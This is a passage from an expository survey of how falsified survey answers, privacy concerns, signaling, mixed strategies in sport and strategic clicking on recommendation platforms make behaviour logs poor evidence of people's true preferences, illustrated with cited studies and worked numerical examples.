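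The researchers treat 50 to 70 percent as an upper bound, because some people may have worried about online surveillance even when answering the lists. The Russian placebos suggest that these estimates could instead be too low. The Chinese lists used statements, and in Russia a list of statements produced a 31-point gap for Castro, about as large as the Chinese gaps. Artificial deflation could therefore explain much of the apparent falsification.

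Undercounting can't explain the answers about fear, though. When asked directly, 8 percent of those who would not protest said they were afraid of the consequences, or about 5 percent of the whole sample. The list estimate was nearly 40 percent, even though undercounting should have lowered it. Careless answers could push estimates in either direction, since people who pick a number at random pull the result toward 50 percent. But about 60 percent of the sample would have had to answer at random to bring Xi's support down from 94 to 67 percent. The surveys are therefore better evidence that many people hide their fear than they are of any particular level of support.

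The surveys also contain a real case like groups A and B. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list estimates, support was about 20 points higher among the Han. If those estimates are right, minorities' greater fear reversed the apparent difference in support when people were asked directly.

Other studies also find falsification but differ on its extent. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, estimated it at 16 to 22 percentage points and found it most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, found that people exaggerated their trust in the central government, but that a majority did trust it.

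Some evidence doesn't depend on lists. In 2006 the Communist Party dismissed its Shanghai chief while a national survey was under way. Jiang and Yang (2015) found in *Lying or Believing?* that expressed support rose sharply afterward. Baik and Shen (2025) later reported in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* that 67 percent of the 119 Shanghai residents interviewed before the purge agreed that it is always correct to follow the government, compared with 83 percent of the 281 interviewed after it.

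Baik and Shen then sorted people by their pattern of answers. After the purge, about 29 percent tended to agree with that statement, or skip it, while giving critical answers to less direct questions. No such group appeared in the earlier interviews. They warn that inconsistent answers can also come from mixed opinions or inattention, and that the method can't detect someone who lies consistently.

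### How falsification distorts regressions

Researchers often want to know why people support a government, and they regress reported support on possible causes. If E is the difference between a person's reported and true support, the slope they find is

true slope + cov(X, E) / var(X).

Falsification does not bias the estimated slope if it is unrelated to X. Otherwise, the bias can be positive or negative. In the two-group example, the true slope for belonging to B is −20 points and the bias is +20, so the estimated slope is zero.

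Li and colleagues examined the popular theory that China's expansion of social welfare made people trust the government more. They compared a 2014 survey that asked directly about trust in county officials with a 2015 survey that used a list experiment. Each had more than 12,000 respondents from the same 74 prefectures. Measured trust was 38 percent with the direct question and 23 percent with the list experiment. When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension reported significantly more trust in officials. In the list data, the relation was close to zero or negative, and not statistically significant.

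The two surveys differed in year and wording, and list data are noisy, so a missing relation is weak evidence on its own. Li and colleagues found similar discrepancies in data from other countries, where researchers had asked both list and direct questions in the same study. In Sri Lanka, the list data showed that Tamils with personal or family ties to rebel groups were more likely to have suffered sexual violence during the war, but the direct answers did not. In Guatemala, the list data indicated that rural residents experienced less vote-buying and more intimidation, but neither relation appeared in the direct answers.

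Falsification may create a relation, as it seems to have done for Chinese welfare, or hide one, as in Sri Lanka. Only hiding a relation makes a discovery algorithm delete a true arrow. Comparing the same person at two times can help with both errors if their tendency to falsify stays constant, because the error then drops out of the difference. Li and colleagues found some support for this approach in the Chinese data. Matching similar respondents and filling in missing answers did not fix the problem.

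### Evidence of sincere answers

Apparent falsification is sometimes a real change of mind. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) told some Russians that two thirds of the country supported the president, and described this as a strong and stable majority. They told others that *only* two thirds did, and described this as the lowest level in recent years. The first message had no clear effect, but the second lowered support by 6 to 11 points across four surveys.

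Learning that others were opposed appears to have changed people's private views, rather than only making them feel safer admitting opposition they already held. Buckley and colleagues tested this by following the messages with a list experiment in an online survey of about 16,000 people. If the message had only made people more honest, the list estimate should have stayed the same, but it fell by 12 points, compared with 11 in the direct answers.

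The list data needed heavy cleaning. Before cleaning, the list implied 72 percent support among people who saw neither message, compared with 56 percent in the direct answers. Many respondents said they supported at most one of the other leaders on the list, then claimed to support all four people on it. Removing inconsistent respondents lowered the list estimate to 56 percent. The drop in support was about the same with or without cleaning, so it is more reliable than the level of support. The margin of error for the drop is about eight points either way, so some falsification remains possible.

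Magalhães and Aarslew (2025), in *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias*, tested whether some Europeans only pretend to favor democracy. Six of the 24 countries in a large survey switched from interviews to questionnaires during the pandemic. If people had been trying to impress interviewers, support for democracy should have dropped in those six countries. It did not, although people there may have attached less importance to minority rights.

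Parallel surveys in Britain and Finland compared answers given with and without an interviewer. Without one, British respondents rated democratic institutions slightly lower, but respondents in both countries were also less accepting of a strong leader above the law. If people were hiding authoritarian views from interviewers, they would have been more accepting. Magalhães and Aarslew suggest that people just choose less positive answers when no interviewer is present.

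They also ran a list experiment in Portugal on whether the government should be able to ignore court rulings it considers politically biased. The list estimate was 3 points below the direct one, so there was no sign of hidden agreement. With only 379 participants, however, the study could have missed as much as 9 points of hidden agreement. These results don't contradict the Chinese ones, since Portuguese voters have little to fear from criticizing the courts. But correcting European answers for falsification would probably add error.

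### When people care what others infer

A list experiment works by changing what an answer reveals. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) studied what an observer can learn when a person's choices are all visible and the person cares about being observed.

In the model, a person picks one option from each of several menus, and an observer infers that the person prefers the chosen option to everything else on the menu. The person knows this, so they rank pairs, each consisting of an option and the preferences that choosing it would reveal. Someone choosing between political blogs *a* and *b* is choosing between "read *a* and be seen to prefer *a* to *b*" and "read *b* and be seen to prefer *b* to *a*."

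Cummings and colleagues impose two conditions on this ranking. Monotonicity means that the person prefers to reveal less about themselves when the option is the same. Separability means that they have a fixed underlying ranking of the options, which determines their choice between options that reveal the same information.

They then prove that any set of choices is compatible with any underlying ranking. A person who always reads *a* may prefer *b* but dislike being seen to prefer it. An observer therefore cannot identify the underlying ranking from the choices, even by designing the menus. The result still holds if the person expects the observer to account for privacy concerns.

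Neither condition directly constrains a choice that the observer sees. Separability applies to options that reveal the same information, but two options on a menu always reveal different comparisons. Monotonicity applies when one set of revealed comparisons contains another, but each choice from a menu of *n* options reveals exactly *n* − 1 comparisons, so no set contains another. The rest of the proof shows that the conditions and the observed choices never combine into a cycle that would require some pair to be better than itself.

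Cummings and colleagues get testable limits by further assuming that privacy penalties add up. Choosing *x* gives the person a value *u*(*x*), minus a penalty *v*(*x*, *y*) for each rejected option *y*, because the choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Some patterns of choice are then impossible. In each row below, adding *y* to the menu makes the person switch.

| Menu without *y* | Choice | Menu with *y* | Choice | What the switch implies |
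|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *z* | *z* | *x*, *y*, *z* | *x* | *v*(*z*, *y*) > *v*(*x*, *y*) |
| *z*, *w* | *w* | *y*, *z*, *w* | *z* | *v*(*w*, *y*) > *v*(*z*, *y*) |
| *x*, *w* | *x* | *x*, *y*, *w* | *w* | *v*(*x*, *y*) > *v*(*w*, *y*) |

In the first row, the new option adds one penalty each to *z* and *x*. The person switches from *z* to *x*, so the penalty on *z* must be larger. Together, the three inequalities imply that *v*(*x*, *y*) is larger than itself, so no one with additive privacy costs could make all six choices.

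Even with the additive assumption, an observer may not be able to learn what someone prefers. If every menu has only two options, a large enough penalty on the rejected one can explain any choice, whatever the values of *u*. The observer needs menus of different sizes, or some evidence of how much the person minds being watched.

The theorem allows for privacy concerns of any size, so it does not imply that they are usually large. Most people, for example, don't care who knows which brand of salt they buy. People who don't know they are being watched choose according to their underlying ranking, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Cummings and colleagues suggest that this gives companies and intelligence agencies a reason to keep their monitoring secret.

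## Signaling and mixed strategies

The last section covered people who wanted observers to learn less about them. People also act so that an observer, such as an employer or a recommendation system, will draw a particular conclusion, or so that an opponent, such as a goalkeeper, can't predict what they will do. In both cases, the action depends on how the other party will respond as well as on what the person wants.

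### Separating and pooling

In the textbook chapter *Signalling*, Rasmusen (2005) describes signaling as a way for someone to communicate their type, which is a hidden trait such as ability, wealth or taste.

Suppose half of all job seekers would produce 700 a week and the other half 400, and employers pay whatever they expect a worker to produce. A certificate doesn't raise output, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing 50 in pay for the more productive workers and 350 for the others. If only the more productive workers earn it, employers pay 700 to workers who have it and 400 to those who don't. After subtracting effort, the more productive workers get 700 − 50 = 650 with the certificate, which is more than 400, so they earn it. The others would get 700 − 350 = 350, which is less than 400, so they don't. This is a separating outcome, in which people of different types choose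 different actions and the action reveals the type.

Now suppose the certificate gets easier and costs the less able workers only 100. They would gain by copying the able workers, so everyone gets the certificate. Employers can no longer tell the two types apart, so they pay everyone the average, 550. Nobody skips the certificate, because employers would assume a worker without one is less able and pay 400. This is called pooling, which means that people with different preferences or qualities choose the same visible action. Both types are equally likely to have the certificate, so the ratio in the first section's version of Bayes' rule is 1, and seeing a certificate doesn't change what employers believe about a worker's ability.

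### Conformity

People with different tastes can pool in the same way. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who care about both their consumption and their status. Status depends on what others infer about a person's predispositions from the person's actions. When status matters enough, many people follow one rigid standard of behavior despite their different tastes, but nobody conforms when it matters little.

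A much simplified version shows where the change happens. Suppose a third of office workers like casual clothes, a third like ordinary clothes and a third like formal ones. Workers who like casual or formal clothes lose 1 point of comfort if they wear ordinary ones. They lose *w* points of esteem if others know they have an unusual taste, and if others only suspect it, they lose a share of *w* proportional to how likely others think it is.

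Let *p* be the share of people with unusual tastes who dress ordinarily anyway. The proportion of people in ordinary clothes who have unusual tastes is then 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). A person with unusual tastes loses 1 + 2*pw*/(1 + 2*p*) by dressing ordinarily and *w* by dressing to taste. The two losses are equal when *p* = (*w* − 1)/2.

| Weight on esteem, *w* | Unusual tastes that conform | Correlation of taste and dress |
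|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 2.9 | 95% | 0.22 |
| 3 or more | 100% | none, since everyone dresses alike |

Partial conformity leaves a lot of information in the log, because the few people who still dress to their own taste clearly reveal their preferences. Even with 95 percent conforming, about 160 people would be enough to detect the correlation. Complete conformity removes the correlation. Any weight of 3 or more has this result, so the argument that exact cancellation has probability zero does not apply.

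Taste still affects what these people wear in private. A graph that includes whether an occasion is public therefore has an arrow from taste to dress, but a log of only public occasions shows no dependence between the two. An analyst who read such a log as a record of preferences would conclude that everyone likes ordinary clothes.

### When the best don't signal

In the certificate example, abler workers signal more. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, showed that the ablest can signal less than those of middling ability if observers have some other, imperfect information about ability. They call this countersignaling.

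Their example is a job interview. Candidates have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 and 900, with as many Lows as Highs. Mediums and Highs got good grades at school and Lows didn't. A candidate can mention good grades, and lying about them costs a Low at least 300. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends every High, no Lows and half of the Mediums. If the interviewer expects only Mediums to mention grades, the candidates can expect these payoffs:

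| Candidate | Mentions good grades | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | at most 400 | 400 |
| Medium | 700 | 650 |
| High | 700 | 900 |

A Medium who says nothing is equally likely to pass for a High or a Low and so can expect 650 on average, which makes mentioning grades safer. A High can rely on the boss, and bragging would only make the High look like a Medium. The interviewer's expectation is therefore correct, and it remains correct if the boss gets a quarter of the Lows and Highs wrong, since a silent High still expects 712.5.

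If half the candidates are Mediums, the correlation between productivity and mentioning grades is only 0.14, and detecting it takes about 400 candidates. If productivity is coded as a rank of 1, 2 or 3, the correlation is exactly zero. This is because the relationship reverses depending on the recommendation. Candidates who mention their grades are less productive than those who don't if their recommendation is good (700 against 900), but more productive if it is bad (700 against 400).

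Everyone who mentions grades is a Medium, so the two variables are dependent and faithfulness holds. But covariance-faithfulness, the version that Kugler and colleagues discuss, fails. An analyst who runs the PC algorithm with a test for linear correlation may delete the line between the variables, while one who compares the three groups will keep it.

Countersignaling can also make people pursue a signal more when it becomes harder to earn. If good grades became so hard to earn that Mediums gave up on them, Highs could no longer stand out by staying silent, so they would start signaling with grades. A simple choice model would struggle to explain this behavior in a log.

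Feltovich and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In each session, students at the University of Pittsburgh drew slips that made four of them High, eight Medium and four Low, and then chose a good or a bad grade. A good grade cost Lows 350 and Mediums 25, but paid Highs 25. A computer set salaries from the grade and a pass-or-fail test. In half the sessions, everyone had an even chance of passing. In the others, Highs always passed, Lows always failed and Mediums passed half the time. The theory predicts that Highs in these sessions should choose bad grades.

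| Rounds 10–12 | Uninformative test | Informative test |
|---|---|---|
| Lows choosing a good grade | 23% | 4% |
| Mediums choosing a good grade | 95% | 75% |
| Highs choosing a good grade | 95% | 56% |
| Correlation of productivity and good grade | 0.66 | 0.43 |

At first, the Highs chose good grades almost every time in both versions. By the last round with an informative test, 44 percent still did, and the correlation had fallen to 0.33. So people can learn to countersignal, even when it means giving up a bonus. But they learned slowly, the difference between Highs and Mediums was not clearly significant, and the correlation was still well above zero.

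### Logos and prices

Berger and Ward (2010), in *Subtle Signals of Inconspicuous Consumption*, found a similar rise and fall in visible branding as price increases. They picked 120 pairs of sunglasses at random from large websites and recorded whether each showed a brand name or logo. Branding was visible on 21 percent of pairs under $50, 84 percent of those between $100 and $300, and 30 percent of those above $500. They also scored the branding on 110 handbags from 0 to 4. The average rose from 0.25 for bags under $100 to 1.42 for those between $200 and $300, then fell to 0.20 above $600. Comparing only the cheapest and most expensive goods would make price seem to have little to do with branding.

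Berger and Ward asked 40 undergraduates to guess the prices of bags from photographs. Among moderately branded bags, ordinary students guessed an average of $166 for the expensive ones and $165 for the cheap ones, while fashion students could tell them apart.

This is weaker evidence for countersignaling than it looks, because the prices describe products, not buyers. Berger and Ward also distinguish their explanation from countersignaling. A High who says nothing sends the same signal as a Low and relies on other information, whereas a quiet handbag is a signal that insiders can read. In one of their experiments, a preference for subtle branding was unrelated to income, and they concluded that knowledge of fashion drove it. A USC news release on a different study of luxury goods gives wealth a larger role. It describes rich people with little need for status who pay extra for quiet goods,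 and equally rich people with more need for status who buy loud ones. If both accounts are partly right, a record of which logos people buy would be poor evidence of their wealth unless it also included what buyers know about fashion and whom they hope to impress.

### The penalty kick

Some people gain by making their actions uninformative. A penalty kick in soccer takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side before seeing where the ball is going. A kicker with a predictable favorite side would lose goals. The solution is a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities so an opponent has no pattern to exploit.

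Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional games, most of them in Spain, Italy and England. In his analysis, "right" is the side to which a kicker shoots most naturally and "left" is the other side, so left-footed players' kicks are mirrored. The percentages of kicks that scored were:

| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
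| Kicker goes left | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kicker goes right | 92.91 | 69.92 |

Let *g* be the probability that the keeper goes left. If one side gave the kicker a better chance, he would always choose it, so the keeper needs a *g* that makes both sides equally good:

58.30*g* + 94.97(1 − *g*) = 92.91*g* + 69.92(1 − *g*)

25.05(1 − *g*) = 34.61*g*

*g* = 25.05 / 59.66 ≈ 0.42

The kicker likewise needs a probability *k* of going left that gives the keeper no better side:

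58.30*k* + 92.91(1 − *k*) = 94.97*k* + 69.92(1 − *k*)

22.99(1 − *k*) = 36.67*k*

*k* = 22.99 / 59.66 ≈ 0.385

With these probabilities, the kicker scores 79.6 percent of the time on either side. Real players' choices come very close to these probabilities. In Palacios-Huerta's data, keepers went left on 42.3 percent of kicks and kickers on 40.0 percent. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use rounded scoring rates to work through the same algebra in *Data*, a set of slides for a game theory course.

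How often a kicker shoots to each side is a poor guide to how good he is at shooting there. Suppose he improves on his right, so that when he shoots there and the keeper goes left, he scores 97 percent of the time instead of 93. In the new equilibrium, he should kick right less often, 57.5 percent of the time instead of 61.5, because keepers will guard that side more. An analyst who took frequent choices as a sign of preference would think he had lost confidence in shooting right.

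### Three independent variables

Consider a log with three columns: the kicker's side, the keeper's side and whether the kick scored. The true graph is

Kick → Goal ← Dive

If both players follow the solution, every pair of columns is independent. Kick and dive are independent because the players choose separately and at the same time. Kick and goal are independent because kicks to either side score 79.6 percent of the time. Dive and goal are independent because the scoring rate is also 79.6 percent whichever way the goalkeeper dives.

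PC therefore deletes all three lines. According to the resulting graph, it makes no difference where anyone kicks or dives. In fact, it makes a large difference every time. When the keeper goes left, kicking left instead of right lowers the chance of a goal by 34.61 points, and when he goes right, it raises the chance by 25.05. The average effect is

0.42 × (−34.61) + 0.58 × 25.05 ≈ 0.

As with the newspaper reader who tosses a coin, testing all three variables together would reveal the effect. The simplest check is to compare kicks where the keeper guessed correctly with kicks where he didn't. Kicks score about 66 percent of the time when he does and 94 percent when he doesn't, and about 65 kicks are enough to detect the difference. An analyst without a record of the dives could not run this check, and the kicker would seem to choose sides for no reason.

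Each player's interests maintain the balance. If keepers went left half the time, kickers would score 81 percent on the right and 77 percent on the left. Kickers would then shoot right more often, which would give keepers a reason to go right. An opponent responds to whatever gap remains, as a feedback controller does, so nobody has to calculate the probabilities in advance.

An opponent's response can also cancel an effect when nobody randomizes. The blog post *Causal faithfulness and the hot hand "fallacy"* discusses basketball players on a hot streak, whose shots are more likely to go in but who are also marked more closely by defenders, which makes their shots harder. If the two effects balance, a hot player scores no more often than usual. Early research found no hot hand, but later studies that accounted for defenders' positions and shot difficulty found evidence of one.

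### Do professionals really mix?

The theory predicts that each player will succeed equally often with each action and that the sequence of choices will be serially independent, meaning that earlier choices don't help predict the next one. Both predictions can be tested with a log.

Palacios-Huerta tested for equal success rates across directions and for serial independence, using the 22 kickers and 20 keepers who had each faced at least 30 penalties. At the 5 percent level, he rejected equal success rates for three of the 42 players and serial independence for two. Chance alone would produce about two rejections in each test. Kickers as a group scored 81.1 percent of the time on the left and 82.7 percent on the right. Keepers dived left on about 41 percent of the kicks aimed left and 40 percent of the others, which supports the independence of kick and dive.

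*Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play* (Dohmen and Sonnabend, 2018) also confirmed both predictions, using penalty kicks from German professional soccer. Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021) describes a later paper in which Palacios-Huerta confirmed them for Diego Maradona's career penalties.

But these samples are small. With 40 kicks, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the two sides only if the difference is at least about 35 percentage points. Pooling helps, and Palacios-Huerta calculated that his joint test would probably have detected keepers going each way half the time. Still, the gap of 1.6 points among the kickers has a margin of error of more than 5 points either way. The data are consistent with both exact cancellation and a modest failure of it.

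Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, looked for such failures in much larger records, covering 3,110,429 baseball pitches from 2002 to 2006 and 127,885 American football plays from 2001 to 2005. They rejected both predictions in both sports.

In baseball, about 65 percent of pitches were fastballs, and batters did better against them. Kovash and Levitt found that OPS, a standard batting statistic, was .753 when the final pitch to a batter was a fastball and .620 when it was anything else. Part of this gap comes from the situations in which pitchers throw fastballs, but it didn't disappear when Kovash and Levitt compared only cases with the same pitcher, batter and count of balls and strikes. Pitchers also alternated too much. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to throw a fastball if the previous pitch had been one.

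In football, the offense chooses between running with the ball and passing it. A pass was worth about 0.075 points more than a run, so teams should have passed more often. They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to pass after a pass, and they were most likely to switch after a play that went badly.

Unequal payoffs alone don't prove a mistake, since a pitch can have benefits that the statistic misses, as fastballs would if they were easier on the arm. Kovash and Levitt considered several such benefits and judged them far too small to explain the gap. The serial pattern is harder to justify, because an opponent who noticed it could exploit it. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting the mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games a year and a football team more than half a game.

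They also describe the deviations as "not enormous in magnitude," and suggest that smaller studies could have missed them. The pattern in fastballs is a serial correlation of roughly −0.04, which takes about 4,700 pitches to detect, more than a pitcher throws in a season. The pattern in football is closer to −0.1 and takes about 780 plays. A series of 40 penalties is too short to detect either. The soccer and baseball results may therefore differ mainly because of sample size, though penalty takers may in fact be better at mixing, since their game is simpler and they have weeks to forget one kick before taking the next.

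Skill at mixing strategies in one setting doesn't seem to transfer well to others. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) had students, professional bridge players, professional poker players and American professional soccer players play simple card games that call for a mixed strategy. All four groups strayed far from the mixed-strategy solution, although an earlier experiment by Palacios-Huerta and a colleague had found that soccer players followed it almost exactly. None of the soccer players in the newer study said, unprompted, that the game reminded them of penalty kicks.

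Experienced professionals thus come close to exact cancellation without clearly reaching it. The remaining dependences are near-violations, which analysts can detect in millions of records but usually not in a single player's record. Exact cancellation may be too much to expect, because an opponent can exploit only the patterns they notice, and a goalkeeper who has watched a kicker 40 times has no more data than the analyst does. When people try to be unpredictable outside a practiced game against an alert opponent, they leave much clearer patterns, which are more likely to show up in a log.

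## Users who act to shape what a platform learns

People who use a music or video platform usually want it to learn what they like. The platform's recommendation system is software that uses a person's past clicks, likes and viewing times to choose what to show them next. Users who know this have reason to consider both whether they would enjoy an item now and how clicking on it would affect later recommendations. They may skip a sentimental song they enjoy because they don't want the platform to recommend similar songs.

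### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model this as a repeated game. In each round, the platform shows an item, the user responds, and the platform updates its estimate of the user's type, which it uses to choose the next item. The platform starts with a list of possible types, each with its own probability of clicking on each item. After every response, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the types more likely to respond that way and lower the probability of the others.

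A naive user always gives the response that benefits them most at that moment, so they behave the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user works out what preferences the platform would eventually infer from each way of behaving. They choose the one that leads to the best long-run recommendations, allowing for the effort of departing from naive behavior. A strategic user's clicks therefore depend on the algorithm as well as on their tastes. The model assumes users know exactly how the algorithm works, which real users don't.

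The main example is a platform that offers horror films and comedies and sorts users into three types: those who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on both. Suppose it has ten films of each kind, and a user likes eight of the horror films and three of the comedies.

If she is naive, she clicks on every film she likes. One click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type, so the platform infers that she likes both and shows her equal amounts of each. She likes 55 percent of what she sees. If she ignores the comedies, the platform infers that she is the horror-only type and shows her horror 99 percent of the time. She then clicks on 79 percent of her recommendations. The platform gains too, because in this example it earns from every click.

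Across all 20 films, the correlation between liking a film and clicking on it falls from 1 to 0.74. Her clicks don't show which comedies she likes, because she ignores them all. The platform would have trouble noticing this, since it has almost stopped showing her comedies and the correlation in the feed she sees is 0.99.

This is not a faithfulness violation. Liking and clicking are still dependent across the catalog. They are independent among comedies because, as long as she keeps to her strategy, liking a particular comedy has no effect on whether she clicks on it. As with the office workers who all dress alike in public, the log shows the same behavior whatever the person's taste.

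The platform mispredicts her clicks when it changes its algorithm. Suppose it considers a filter that hides violent and crude films. The filter would remove the seven comedies she dislikes and eight of the horror films, leaving one horror film that she likes and one that she doesn't. The platform estimates that she clicks on 80 percent of horror films, whichever they are, and never on comedies, so it predicts slightly fewer clicks with the filter. In fact, she would start clicking only on comedies, and would then like about 99 percent of her recommendations.

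Cen and colleagues prove that large errors of this kind can occur even if the platform can represent almost any pattern of behavior and the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one. They prove this for some combinations of tastes and algorithm changes, but not for typical ones.

### How strategy changes the correlation

Users can influence an algorithm by exaggerating a taste as well as by hiding one. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) describes a fan of niche content who likes, comments on and watches it more often than they want to in the moment, so that the platform will keep recommending it. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models users who choose what to consume during a trial period to shape their later recommendations. In the model, users exaggerate what sets them apart from others, which particularly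 affects people with minority tastes.

Suppose jazz fans naturally play jazz 60 percent of the time and everyone else plays it 40 percent of the time. A platform that classifies listeners by the majority of their first five plays would recognize 68 percent of the jazz fans. If the fans instead played jazz 90 percent of the time during those plays, it would recognize 99 percent. But the fans would have to give up some of the other music they enjoy, and the platform would overestimate how much jazz they want.

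The table shows how different strategies affect the correlation between liking an item and clicking on it, for someone who likes half of what the platform shows.

| Behavior | Clicks on liked items | Clicks on disliked items | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to the moment | 60% | 20% | 0.41 |
| Exaggerates | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Hides some likes | 40% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Hides more likes | 20% | 20% | 0 |
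| Clicks against their taste | 20% | 60% | −0.41 |

The fourth row can be a faithfulness violation. If people worry most about getting too much of the things they enjoy, liking an item has two effects on clicks that cancel out, because enjoyment raises the click rate by 40 points and worry lowers it by 40. But a user who hides likes is trying to get a better feed, and has no reason to hide just enough of them to make the correlation zero. As with opposing tastes in film, the correlation in the pooled log also disappears if half of all users behave as in the first row and half as in the last.

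Acting strategically can also make users' clicks a better guide to what they want on reflection and a worse guide to what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people whose deliberate judgment conflicts with their impulses, and who commit to a pattern of engagement to steer the algorithm. For example, someone who enjoys celebrity gossip but wants to see less of it might stop clicking on it.

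### The music player experiment

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people adapt to an algorithm. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart each song, or jump ahead in it. The player chose songs at random, so differences in behavior could not come from differences in the recommendations.

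The researchers varied two beliefs, assigning people to each version at random.

- **Whether behavior had later consequences.** They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes.
- **What the algorithm measured.** After the first session, they told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no such information and just heard that they should behave as they would on a platform like Spotify.

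The first comparison is a proxy for interaction length in the 2023 model, because people who expect recommendations have later interactions to plan for. The table gives the average change in the number of actions per session.

| Message | Compared with | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes matter more | no information | +2.9 | not significant | not significant |
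| Listening time matters more | no information | −3.0 | not significant | not significant |
| You will get recommendations | general study | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

People who heard that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, versus 6.4 among those who heard that listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations also spent about 18 percent less time on each song, apparently to give the algorithm more feedback. The evidence that people adjusted their listening time to the algorithm was weaker. Listening times varied more from song to song when people thought the algorithm measured listening time, as they would if people stayed longer on songs they wanted more of and left others sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

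The researchers found no consistent age difference in strategic behavior, although they had expected younger people to be more strategic. Younger participants who expected recommendations responded mainly by skipping more songs, while older ones responded mainly by using more likes and dislikes. The promise of recommendations led frequent users of music platforms to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users.

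Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues doubt this explains the results, because people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, although the message did not mention likes. People who were promised recommendations also changed their behavior, although the promise gave no hint about which actions mattered.

If people were trying to improve their own recommendations, as the researchers suggest, information about the algorithm should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. People who expected no recommendations may have been following habits from other platforms or trying to help the study.

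The experiment shows that likes depend on what people believe about the algorithm. It does not show whether likes became better or worse evidence of taste, because none of the main outcomes measured how much participants enjoyed each song. The extra likes could be honest reactions that participants would otherwise not have recorded, which would make the log more informative.

### What people say they do

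After the sessions, 53 percent of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs. The researchers also asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on real platforms. ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times and, on average, classified 47 percent as clearly strategic, 28 percent as not strategic and 25 percent as unclear. The 47 percent figure is only a rough estimate because its standard deviation was 19 percentage points. The question's examples of strategic behavior may also have encouraged people to say yes.

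Some participants said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones would not fill their feed. Others browsed privately or kept several accounts, and some searched for a product to see advertisements for it. One YouTube user described clicking "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, to be "purposefully unpredictable."

Another participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like in the experiment, hoping for more punk. Suppose a listener enjoys 70 percent of punk songs and 30 percent of other songs, and hears equal numbers of each. If they like only the songs they enjoy, the correlation between likes and enjoyment is 1, and the correlation between likes and punk is 0.4. If they like every punk song and nothing else, the two correlations swap. The log then shows that they want punk, but not which punk songs they enjoy.

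Later surveys also found that many people try to steer their recommendations. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports answers from 234 TikTok users and 392 Netflix users. A little over half on each platform said they used thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of something. When they saw content they didn't want to see again, 51 percent on TikTok and 31 percent on Netflix said they scrolled past it faster than they otherwise would, or changed how they interacted with other content. Only 11 percent on TikTok and 7 percent on Netflix said they watched or liked things they didn't particularly like out of politeness or to support a creator. Most of this behavior probably strengthens the link between taste and clicks, since people who give a thumbs-up to get more of something usually like it.

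The study also put the questions to AI simulations of the same people. Nearly all the simulated Netflix users said they used thumbs ratings to steer recommendations, compared with 54 percent of the real ones, so simulated users would not reliably show how common the behavior is.

Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* and found that they often used ordinary actions, such as clicking and skipping, as deliberate signals. Some did so to make their feed more varied. A person who skips cat videos for this reason may still enjoy them, but an analyst who sees only the skips could conclude that the person dislikes them.

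People also click to change what others see. In a survey of 100 Americans, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had interacted with content or avoided it to influence other people's feeds. To influence their own recommendations, 68 had interacted with content and 62 had avoided it. One person liked, shared and saved a stranger's fundraising video so that more people would see it. Such clicks can make a log less accurate about the people who click but more useful for others. In the researchers' model, a platform with limited data fails to learn a minority's tastes until enough members of the majority click on something the minority likes.

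Field evidence shows that clicks with a temporary cause can have lasting effects on a feed, which is part of the reasoning behind strategic clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment on a real platform in which a temporary campaign changed users' behavior. The recommendation system learned from this behavior, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The experiment did not test whether users were acting strategically.

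These studies cover feeds, films and music, not AI assistants. Someone who gives a chatbot's good answer a low rating to get shorter answers in future would have a similar motive, but the surveys can't show how often people do this.

### How common is strategic use?

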